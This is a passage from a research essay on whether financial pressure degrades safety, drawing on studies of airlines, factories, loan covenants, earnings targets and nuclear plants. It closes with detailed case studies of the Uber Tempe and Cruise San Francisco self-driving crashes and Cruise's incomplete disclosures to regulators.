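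To get around this, Dyck and colleagues compared companies that had just gone public, when all of them face similar scrutiny. Counting only class actions that courts didn't dismiss, shareholders sued 8.6% of the venture-backed companies over events that began within two years of listing, compared with 3.4% of the others. Adjusting for industry, size and growth narrowed the gap only from 5.2 percentage points to 4.4. This is decent evidence that venture financing is associated with more deception. It is much weaker evidence about physical danger, because investors were among the victims in 89% of the cases brought by the US securities regulator, and the general public in only 6.5%.

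### Investors as monitors

Investors can also restrain founders by sitting on the board, asking for test results and dismissing a reckless chief executive. Laux cites an estimate that investors or boards have replaced about 60% of founders as chief executive by the time a company goes public. Dyck and colleagues found that a start-up was 88% more likely to commit fraud if its founders controlled the board than if investors controlled it or shared control. Their revised abstract, which covers 654 cases, drops that figure but still links fraud to contracts that favor founders.

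How much investors restrain a company on safety depends on what they care about. A venture fund expects most of its companies to disappoint and a few to earn enough to make up for the rest. Wansley points out that such a fund loses about as much when a start-up collapses in scandal as when it never finds a customer. The fund's managers may therefore look harder for signs that a lorry won't sell than for signs that it could kill someone.

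Many investors also seem to have been watching less closely. Dyck and colleagues cite research showing that venture investors controlled 60% of start-up boards after the second funding round in 2003, but only 25% in 2013. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025) describes investors who rush their checks, or rely on checks they assume others have made, to keep a reputation for being friendly to founders. Some lawyers defend limited monitoring. *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, treats it and tolerance of failure as part of a model that has been very good at supporting innovation.

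### When money is plentiful

Patient investors, who promise enough money to finish the project however long it takes, would remove the deadline. In the shipping example, removing the deadline is enough to make the start-up wait. But the promise also removes the investors' power to stop funding the project, and the founders in Roth's model waste more when they have more money left. Jensen thought that many start-ups of the late 1990s had received too much money too quickly. The online toy shop eToys built enough capacity for $500 million in sales, never sold more than $200 million, and filed for bankruptcy 21 months after its shares began trading.

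Dyck and colleagues found more fraud among companies that had raised their first round in a boom. When investors were paying one standard deviation more for young companies in an industry, the later fraud rate was 27% higher. This fits poorly with the idea that founders misbehave because they are short of money. However, investors competing for deals in a boom also check companies less and give founders more control, so lax oversight could explain the result better than plentiful cash does.

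A lorry start-up with enough money for three years can afford to test its brakes in the rain, but also to put 500 lorries on the road instead of five, which exposes far more people to any fault it has missed. Investors could promise the money in advance and release it whenever the lorry passes agreed safety tests. The founders would then have no deadline to meet, but they would have a reason to make the test results look good.

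## Do less profitable companies have more accidents in older industries?

Airlines and manufacturers have kept accident records for decades, and many publish their accounts. Economists have used both to test whether companies become less safe when they are short of money. These studies mostly follow whole groups of companies, including those that had no accidents, so the results don't depend on a few famous disasters. Most found more accidents or injuries where money was tighter, but the differences are fairly small, and some of the evidence suggests the opposite.

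### Airlines with low profits

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose measured profitability by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, which is negative when an airline loses money on its operations. An accident was any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. The average airline had 1.3 accidents a year, and most weren't fatal.

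Airlines that fly more have more accidents, so Rose's equation starts from the number of flights:

*N* = *F* × exp(*bm* + *z*)

Here *N* is the expected number of accidents in a year, *F* is the number of flights, and *m* is the airline's margin in the previous year. *z* covers other influences on risk, such as flight length and the technology of the time. Rose used the previous year's margin so that the cost of an accident couldn't distort it.

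The estimate of *b* was −0.97, so a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference between these airlines, was associated with about 7% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. By comparison, airlines in Alaska had about three and a half times as many accidents per flight as similar airlines elsewhere.

This estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years. That comparison makes it harder to attribute the result to some managers being better than others at both profits and safety.

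The link was strongest at small airlines, those with fewer than 75,000 flights a year. Rose's estimates for them imply 14% to 19% fewer accidents for the same 7.6-point rise in margin, while the six largest airlines showed no clear link. There were too few accidents to be sure the groups differed, so Rose also looked at incidents, hazardous events that stop short of an accident. From 1981 to 1986, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines. At the largest airlines, higher margins went with more reported incidents. Airlines report some incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more of them.

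The small airlines are the closest match in this research to loss-making start-ups. They included recent entrants such as New York Air and Midway, and their average operating margin in 1981–86 was slightly below zero. Among these airlines, lower profits predicted worse safety records. But Rose also tested working capital, the amount by which a company's short-term assets exceed its short-term debts, which comes closer to measuring how long its money will last. Small airlines with more working capital reported *more* incidents, while medium-sized ones with more reported fewer. Rose found this hard to interpret.

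Other studies of airlines mostly agree that less profitable airlines have more accidents. Rose cites a study of 105 airlines by William Evans, which produced a nearly identical but less precise estimate. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, found the same pattern using more years of data from after the government deregulated the industry in 1978. Several earlier studies found little connection, which Rose attributes to their small samples.

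### Margins, debt and factory safety

Factories offer more data because workers get hurt much more often than airliners crash. In *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, Golbe and Filer examined 5,492 safety inspections conducted between 1972 and 1987 at 793 American plants in thirteen industries, including steel, cars and shipbuilding. The inspectors came from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, or its state equivalents.

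Plants whose owners had higher operating margins had fewer serious violations. The estimates imply that a margin 5.5 points higher goes with about 18% fewer serious violations after adjusting for industry and for lasting differences between plants, or about 33% fewer without the industry adjustment. Golbe and Filer later narrowed this finding to companies with the lowest margins.

Among companies with low or negative margins, those with more debt had fewer serious violations, the opposite of what risk-shifting theory predicts. This result depends on adjusting for differences between plants. Without that adjustment, more debt was associated with more violations. Golbe and Filer preferred the adjusted version, which fits their data better. They suggested that lenders may watch indebted companies more closely or that managers may be trying harder to avoid bankruptcy.

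However, violation records don't measure injuries directly. An indebted company might keep the guards on its machines, which an inspector can see, while it cuts training and makes tired people work longer shifts. More than 70% of the inspections found no serious violation, and some of those plants will still have been dangerous. Inspectors also visit some plants more often than others, so the records partly reflect where they chose to look. Schell (2005) tried to correct for this in *Exploring the Relationship Between Profit-Squeeze and Occupational Safety and Health Violations*, a smaller study of 77 companies, and found only mixed support for a link between falling profits and violations.

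Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, combined a government survey of workplace injuries with the accounts of 2,251 listed American companies from 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces. They compared each workplace's injury rate across years, adjusting for changes in each industry and state. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation in the sample), its injury rate was 5.6% higher the following year. The rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day was 6.5% higher.

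Those percentages are relative to the average injury rate. About four workers in a hundred were injured each year, so a 5.6% increase means roughly one more injury a year for every 430 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that this is larger than existing estimates of how much a workplace's injury rate changes after an OSHA inspection that ends in a fine.

Injuries rose with earlier debt but were unrelated to later debt, so the cost of injuries is unlikely to have driven companies to borrow. In a simple comparison, companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself in different years. Perhaps well-run companies tend to have both more cash and fewer injuries.

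### When money suddenly becomes scarce

A company's debts and profits depend on its own decisions, which may also affect safety. A better test would be to randomly give money to some companies and take it from others. Cohn and Wardlaw found three events that came close to this.

In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which helped only companies with foreign profits. The financial crisis of 2007–08 made it hard to replace old loans with new ones, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due. The price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008 before collapsing. These swings changed how much cash oil companies had to spend, including on their workplaces outside the oil business.

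Injury rates changed in the expected direction all three times. Relative to similar workplaces elsewhere, they fell by about 2.4% of the average after the tax cut and rose by about 2.8% in the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw scaled these results up to a large change in cash flow (one standard deviation) and got effects of between 8.4% and 11.9%. These larger figures are less certain because they rely on estimates of how much money each event gave or cost the companies.

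Each comparison has a weakness. The oil comparison covers 150 workplaces owned by only 19 companies. In the credit crisis comparison, the companies with debt falling due differed from the others in industry and in their earlier injury trends. The tax comparison is more reliable, although one version of it loses statistical significance when the comparison workplaces come from the same industries. But it is hard to think of one other explanation that fits a tax cut, a credit crisis and an oil boom. Together, the three comparisons are probably the best evidence that scarce cash causes injuries.

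Lenders may be part of the reason. A loan contract often requires the borrower to meet a financial threshold, such as short-term assets worth at least 1.5 times its short-term debts. A company at 1.52 is in much the same condition as one at 1.48, but only the second has broken the contract. That company's lender can demand early repayment, and can use that threat to raise the interest rate or push for cuts.

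*Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) uses this cutoff to study 2,049 American companies from 2000 to 2017. In the year after a company broke a loan condition, it had 22% more of what the paper calls accidents. Among companies within 20% of the threshold, the increase was 25%. In the example, that range would run from 1.2 to 1.8, so some of these companies differed more than the two at 1.48 and 1.52.

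These "accidents" are OSHA enforcement cases. Some follow serious injuries, but others begin with a complaint or a planned inspection, and workers may complain more when their employer is laying people off. Chatterjee and colleagues partly addressed this by checking a separate OSHA survey of injuries and illnesses, where rates also rose after companies broke loan conditions. They found no statistically clear increase in enforcement cases at the most heavily unionized companies, or at companies with a credit rating. But the estimate for rated companies was about two-thirds as large as for unrated ones and much less precise, so the two groups may not differ.

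This result helps to explain Gilje's finding that oil companies cut risky exploration as they got into financial trouble. Lenders who discourage risky exploration may also press for savings on maintenance and staff, so the company takes less financial risk but more safety risk. A start-up without loans has no lenders to press it, but its investors can press for savings too.

### Pressure to meet a target

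A company can have plenty of cash and still put off a repair. Suppose a manufacturer has $50 million in the bank and is heading for a profit of $31 million, just above the $30 million that stock-market analysts expect. A $2 million repair would reduce the profit to $29 million, so the managers may wait until the next financial year to avoid disappointing shareholders. A company with only $1 million left would put off the same repair because it couldn't pay for it, so more cash would solve its problem but not the first company's.

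In *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), Caskey and Ozel found higher injury rates at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The companies that narrowly succeeded also tended to have heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending. This suggests that a shortage of money isn't the whole explanation, because if it were, the companies that missed their forecasts should have had the most injuries.

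Airlines show a similar pattern. Peter Madsen, a management researcher, studied 133 American airlines and their 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007. According to a summary by his university, BYU, accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit goal. The risk fell by 7% for every 10% that its performance was above or below the goal. An airline that usually earned a margin of 4% would therefore have been at greater risk in a year heading for 3.9% than in a year of heavy losses.

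This doesn't fit easily with Rose, whose equation allows accidents only to rise or fall steadily as margins change. If risk peaks near the target, that equation can slope either way, depending on how many airlines in the sample are above or below their targets. Madsen thinks this is why earlier studies contradicted each other. The pattern also held for 5,829 less serious incidents. Some caution is needed because the accidents ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane, and because Madsen seems to have inferred the targets from airlines' recent performance, which may not be what their managers were aiming for.

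In both studies, the companies furthest below their targets were not the most dangerous. This is evidence against gambling for resurrection, at least in these industries. A start-up whose target is a funding milestone may behave differently, because missing it can mean running out of money.

Profitable incumbents can have deadly accidents too. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, killed 11 in 2010. Both companies were earning billions of dollars a year. Boeing also had future business to protect, since airlines had another 4,636 of the aircraft on order in February 2019, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*.

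An earlier BP accident, the 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at its Texas City refinery, is more informative about the role of money. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the US Chemical Safety Board blamed the explosion partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP could certainly have afforded the replacement. People remember these cases because of the deaths, so we can't use them to judge whether profitable companies have accidents more or less often than others.

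### Evidence that points the other way

Regulated utilities, whose prices the authorities set, once owned America's nuclear reactors. After states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent companies, which had more reason to care about profit. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same period. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also generated more electricity.

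A reactor that is shut down after a safety problem has no electricity to sell. That matters more to an owner who depends on market prices than to a utility whose regulator lets it recover its costs. Hausman (2014) makes this point in a summary of the work, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, and concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. No American reactor melted down in these years, so the data can only show changes in less serious problems. The new owners were also seeking profits, not running out of money. Hausman notes that some aging plants might struggle to stay profitable in the longer run, but the study doesn't show how safely a failing owner would run one.

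Companies with low profits sometimes also react more strongly to danger. INSEAD Knowledge describes a study of how airlines responded to an accident that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, the less profitable ones increased their sales of aircraft by 55%, compared with 29% at the more profitable ones. They tended to replace these with models considered more reliable. The researchers thought weak airlines were more afraid that another accident would put them out of business. A founder with everything in one company might be careful for the same reason. The researchers also accepted that low margins tend to go with worse safety records. Senior managers decide which aircraft to buy and know what a crash would do to the company, but they may give less attention to cuts elsewhere in the airline.

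*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years. It measured safety by claims for injuries that kept a worker off work for at least three days or risked permanent disability. Organizations with such claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the researchers had expected the opposite.

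If this is right, some companies become profitable incumbents partly by spending less on safety. The benefit of having claims was greatest for large, old companies, which could most easily have afforded to prevent the injuries. Companies with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing, and expensive claims were more likely to make young, small or fast-growing companies close sooner. So a start-up may have more to lose than an incumbent from injuring its workers, but less money to spend on protecting them.

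The researchers adjusted for growth, output per worker, industry and other factors, but their data couldn't show why companies with claims lasted longer. A company that lasts for twenty years has more time to injure someone than one that closes after two, and a busy company may have both more injuries and better prospects. Cohn and Wardlaw found that listed companies with more injuries were worth 6.1% less the following year for each standard deviation increase in the injury rate. Injuries may reduce what investors will pay for a company without making it more likely to close. Neither study proves that injuries caused the differences in survival or value.

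### How far this applies to companies valued for the future

These studies provide more evidence on low profits than on the other two conditions that a cash-poor start-up combines, but they provide less evidence on actual losses than on low profits. In Golbe and Filer's data, only a little over 3% of inspections were at plants whose owners had a negative operating margin. Rose's small airlines are a better sample of loss-making companies, but their losses were tiny compared with those of a technology start-up. The delivery-robot maker with $200 million in revenue and $500 million in operating costs has a margin of −150%. Under Rose's equation, its accident rate would be more than four times that of a company that breaks even. That estimate is meaningless, because no group of airlines in the data came anywhere near such a margin, and because the robot maker has enough cash for four years.

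The evidence on runway is indirect and mixed. Companies became less safe when debts fell due in a credit crisis or a lender gained power over them, which suggests an approaching shortage of money matters. But cash balances didn't predict injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, and Rose's results for working capital went in both directions. None of these studies measured how many months a company could operate before its money ran out, or followed one through successive funding rounds.

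These studies don't test what happens when a company's valuation depends on a capability it has yet to build. In half of the loan study's observations, the company's shares were worth less than about one and a half times its net assets in the accounts, so investors weren't paying mainly for something it had yet to build. The research on earnings forecasts comes closest, because it covers managers trying to satisfy investors, but a forecast of next quarter's profit is very different from a promise of driverless lorries.

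All of these companies were also already flying aircraft, running reactors or making steel. The studies can show whether their finances affected how carefully they did it. A driverless-lorry company must first decide when its product is safe enough for public roads, and the studies don't cover any comparable decision.

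## What part did money play in the Uber and Cruise crashes?

Uber and Cruise each had to decide when an unproven driverless car was safe enough for public roads, and each then had a crash that investigators documented in unusual detail. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet.

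Both programs were loss-making units of larger companies. General Motors (GM), which owned about 80% of Cruise, was highly profitable. Uber had an operating loss of about $4 billion in 2017 but had billions in cash. The official records establish what the cars did and much of what the companies knew. They contain far less about money, so any account of its role depends on former employees, press reports and inference.

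### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own driving system. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't assign blame.

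| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switched back and forth between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The system classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
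| 1.2 | 43 mph | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognized an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the wheel |

The system first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, and the car needed only about 70 feet to stop at full braking. But each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so as she walked across the road, it kept treating her as a new object with no known direction. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

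Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but the operator got no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

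The Volvo also came with emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking switched on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

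This left the operator as the last protection, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

### Fewer people watching

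Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that the change let it put more test cars on the road, and that a new tablet had made recording simpler. But the operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had nobody beside her to object to her using a phone.

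Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, video reviews found 18 operators using phones against the rules, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash.

The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in it.

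The NTSB made no finding about financial pressure in the Uber crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to keep them from losing concentration. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Further factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

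Uber fixed many of these problems within nine months. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car, changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay, and hired experienced safety managers. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. By then the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent, so the result doesn't prove that six more months of ordinary testing would have saved Herzberg. But it does show that the problems were solvable and that Uber mainly needed time to solve them.

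### The chief executive's visit

Five days after the crash, the New York Times reported that the unit had been under pressure to impress Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive since 2017. Khosrowshahi had considered closing the unit before deciding that it mattered to Uber's future. He was due to visit the Arizona operation in April 2018, and its managers wanted to give him a ride without glitches. The cars were reportedly struggling to average 13 miles before an operator had to step in. Business Insider later published employees' accounts that managers had limited the car's hard braking and swerving partly to make the ride more comfortable.

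If these reports are right, Uber's engineers were preparing for an internal demonstration much like the one a start-up gives investors before a funding round. The person who controlled the money was coming to see the car, and sudden braking for plastic bags would make a bad impression. That would link money to one of the design choices that made the crash worse.

But Uber also had a safety reason to limit sudden braking. Its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. A car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be hit this way. The design could therefore have come from engineers trying to avoid rear-end crashes, managers trying to please Khosrowshahi, or both.

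The evidence that money led Uber to remove the second operator is weaker. Uber made the change within weeks of Khosrowshahi's arrival, which suggests a connection, but managers could have planned it before then. Uber's stated reason was that putting more cars on the road would speed up testing. Faster testing would help a unit that had to justify its existence, but it would also help one with a secure budget that wanted to beat its rivals.

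Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, gave a different explanation in a statement attached to the report. He thought Uber removed the second person because testing was going so well that the job no longer seemed necessary. That is hard to reconcile with reports that the unit was struggling to meet its targets, although managers could have worried about progress without worrying about safety.

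### How Cruise's car misread a collision

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside to take over. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. The Nissan's driver fled.

The robotaxi then started moving again. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why and published a summary of its findings. The driving system had classified the collision as an impact to the car's side, not its front. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after such a collision and to stay put only after a more serious one. A mapping error also kept the system from detecting that the car was already in the outermost lane. So the robotaxi drove forward at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. It could have continued for 100 feet, but it stopped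 because one of its wheels was spinning against her leg and the system registered the difference in wheel speeds as a fault.

The Cruise crash looks more like a technical failure than a gamble. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, and few engineers would have thought to test this sequence of events. Another year of testing might not have found the fault.

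There is some evidence on the other side. For *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup...*, Mathews (2024) interviewed 11 former employees and contract workers. One said the cars couldn't detect objects too close to the ground, and that colleagues joked about running over the mayor's cat. If that is accurate, some staff knew about a weakness that may have mattered when a person was lying under the car. But this is one anonymous account, and another former employee said Cruise tested the cars thoroughly before its first paid rides in 2022.

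### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's behavior over the following days damaged the company more than the fault in its software did. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the resulting report (Cruise, 2024) with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides.

The first news stories wrongly implied that the robotaxi alone had hit the woman. Cruise had video of the Nissan hitting her first, and its executives spent the night trying to correct the story. They showed journalists a clip that ended just before the robotaxi reached her. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved forward after the collision. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise began meeting officials later that day, but the company left its press statement unchanged.

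In meetings with the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise employees played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging. The employee sharing it had a bad internet connection, so the officials may not have seen all of it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The city's police, fire and transport officials saw the video clearly that afternoon, and one of them asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it.

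NHTSA received a copy of the full video the same day. But Cruise's written report to the agency left out the dragging, though it should have covered what happened after the collision. The next report, nine days after the crash, left it out too. After the DMV meeting, one employee wrote that the company was "kind of lucky they didn't ask" about the car's movement. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, stating that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

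Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging by showing regulators the video without describing it, and that the evidence the firm reviewed did not establish that anyone intended to mislead them. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Those findings now look generous, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

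The most important safety decision came the day after the crash, when Cruise chose to keep its cars on the road. Members of its safety and engineering teams had asked whether to ground the fleet until the fault was fixed. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, replied that the data didn't justify it. Cruise's driverless cars kept running in San Francisco for another three weeks, until the DMV intervened. Cruise recalled the software in November.

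### A billion dollars by 2025

Cruise had lost nearly $6 billion since the end of 2019 and had publicly set a target of $1 billion in annual revenue by 2025. According to Mathews, a person who worked there said the internal goal for the end of 2023 was $150 million a year. Even if Cruise had met that goal, its revenue would have had to grow almost sevenfold in the next two years. If each robotaxi had earned $200 every day of the year, Cruise would have needed nearly 14,000 of them to reach $1 billion. It had 70 on the road in San Francisco at the end of 2022.

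The same person said that Vogt was making decisions about where to put cars "on the fly at night." Others described clashes over whether the cars were ready, which got worse as the fleet grew in 2023. Some worried about cars that froze at intersections or stopped when an emergency vehicle passed. During the first launch in 2022, Cruise had shrunk or stopped the fleet even for small problems. If these accounts are accurate, Cruise became less cautious as its targets became more demanding. But all the accounts come from former employees, who spoke after the company had publicly collapsed and laid off about 900 people.

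Cruise was not short of money. GM had put more than $10 billion into it over eight years, and earned about that much in profit in 2022 alone. Cruise was much like the invented lorry unit with a rich parent, in that its managers needed to keep GM willing to pay. One former employee described the mood: "GM expects us to produce. We have to get on the road."

It is hard to tell how much of this pressure came from GM. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, chaired Cruise's board, and GM executives held four of its seven seats. Barra had disagreed with Cruise's previous chief executive, Dan Ammann, about when to take the company public. Ammann left at the end of 2021, and Vogt began offering rides in driverless cars within about two months. On the day the DMV suspended Cruise's permit, Barra was telling financial analysts about Cruise's plans to expand.

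Quinn Emanuel's report doesn't help much here. Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes none of GM's and almost nothing about how the two companies dealt with each other. The law firm, whose clients included GM, concludes in a footnote that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM," but gives little detail to support this.

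The report does say that GM urged Cruise to tell NHTSA about the dragging, which Cruise finally did in its 30-day filing. That fits the idea that a profitable incumbent has more to lose from a scandal. GM sells millions of ordinary cars under NHTSA's supervision, so it had a good reason to want its subsidiary to be honest with the agency. But the report doesn't identify who at GM intervened, or what they said about expansion before the crash, so we can't tell whether GM mostly restrained Cruise or mostly pressured it.

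The law firm also said that its mandate did not include assessing the safety of Cruise's cars and operations. Its report is therefore good evidence about who knew what after the crash, but not about whether revenue targets had led Cruise to expand too early.

### What the crashes cost

Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission to test there. Uber closed the Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. They did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

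The unit was still valuable after the crash. In April 2019 Toyota, the parts maker Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to invest $1 billion in it, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. In December 2020, during a pandemic that had badly hurt its taxi business, Uber gave the unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer, in exchange for shares. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The crash had delayed Uber's self-driving work and damaged its reputation, but it was probably not the only reason for the sale.

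Cruise's penalties were larger but still small for a company of its size:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured woman | $8 million to $12 million |
| NHTSA penalty for incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| Criminal fine for the false report | $500,000 |
| California Public Utilities Commission penalty | $112,500 |

The three penalties come to about $2.1 million. Adding the highest estimate of the settlement brings Cruise's total to around $14 million, or roughly 0.14% of what GM had invested. The other consequences were much more expensive. Cruise withdrew its cars nationwide, laid off 24% of its staff and lost Vogt and most of its other leaders. GM cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion. According to Mathews, GM's offer for employees' shares fell from about $25 each at the end of 2023 to $11 or $12 early the next year.

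GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved Cruise's work into driver assistance for ordinary cars. It blamed the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. The crash had contributed to both problems, because Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept expanding while Cruise's cars were off the road.

Both companies therefore had a strong financial reason to avoid a serious crash, even though the fines were small. Their managers either underestimated the chance of a crash or thought that slowing down was a bigger threat to the program. Regulators could correct the underestimate by demanding better evidence of safety, but whether managers see slowing down as the bigger threat depends on whoever provides the money.

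After the Uber crash, officials focused on evidence that testing was safe. When Herzberg died, Arizona didn't require developers to apply for permission to test with a person in the car. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety assessments, but only 16 had done so by late 2019, while 62 had permits to test in California. In letters that December, NTSB (2019) urged NHTSA to make the assessments compulsory and to evaluate them, and asked Arizona to have experts review each application. Pennsylvania had already published new testing guidance, and officials there said the crash had strongly influenced it.

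Two weeks after the Cruise crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into how the company's cars behaved around pedestrians. NHTSA's closing record, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists mandatory crash reports and social media as the sources that prompted it. The investigation covered 950 vehicles and ended in January 2025, a month after GM stopped funding the robotaxis. None of the NTSB's recommendations after Uber's Tempe crash concerned a developer's finances, and the penalties against Cruise were for what it had told officials, not for how fast it had expanded.

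### Did money cause the lapses?

The table below separates the reasons that the companies or official investigators gave for each lapse from the evidence that money played a part.

| Lapse | Reason on record | Evidence about money |
|---|---|---|
| Uber delayed emergency braking | To avoid reacting to false alarms | Reported: managers wanted a smooth ride for the chief executive |
| Uber removed the second operator | To run more test cars, with a simpler tablet | Inferred: the unit had to prove its worth |
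| Uber had no safety manager or plan | None | None |
| Cruise's car misread the collision | Software and mapping faults | Reported: some staff thought the company was expanding too soon |
| Cruise didn't mention the dragging | Executives were preoccupied with correcting the news | Inferred: bad publicity threatened its expansion |
| Cruise kept its cars on the road | The data didn't justify stopping | Inferred: stopping would have delayed its growth |

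A shortage of cash is a poor explanation for most of these failures. A unit with 1,000 employees could afford a safety manager. Uber already had the cameras and only needed to have more of the recordings watched. Cruise could have told the DMV about the dragging in one sentence. Neither the NTSB nor Quinn Emanuel reported that a manager gave up a safety measure because the unit couldn't afford it, although Quinn Emanuel wasn't asked to look for such cases.

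Pressure to show progress explains more than the size of the budget does. If Uber had doubled the unit's budget but kept the April visit, the unit's managers would still have wanted more cars on the road and a smooth ride. If Uber had instead kept the budget the same and promised not to close the unit for three years, they would have had less reason to hurry. They might have kept the second operator until the software could recognize a person pushing a bicycle. On this view, the danger came from having to satisfy someone who could end the program, and the losses mattered because they gave that person a reason to end it.

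Financial pressure plausibly contributed to the Uber crash. Several press accounts describe the pressure, and one connects it to the braking. Its role in the Cruise crash is less certain. Cruise's targets probably encouraged it to put more cars on the road, which made it more likely that one would meet a rare situation the software couldn't handle. With a tenth as many cars, Cruise would have taken about ten times as long to drive five million miles and might have found the fault before the crash. But nobody has shown that the targets caused the fault itself.

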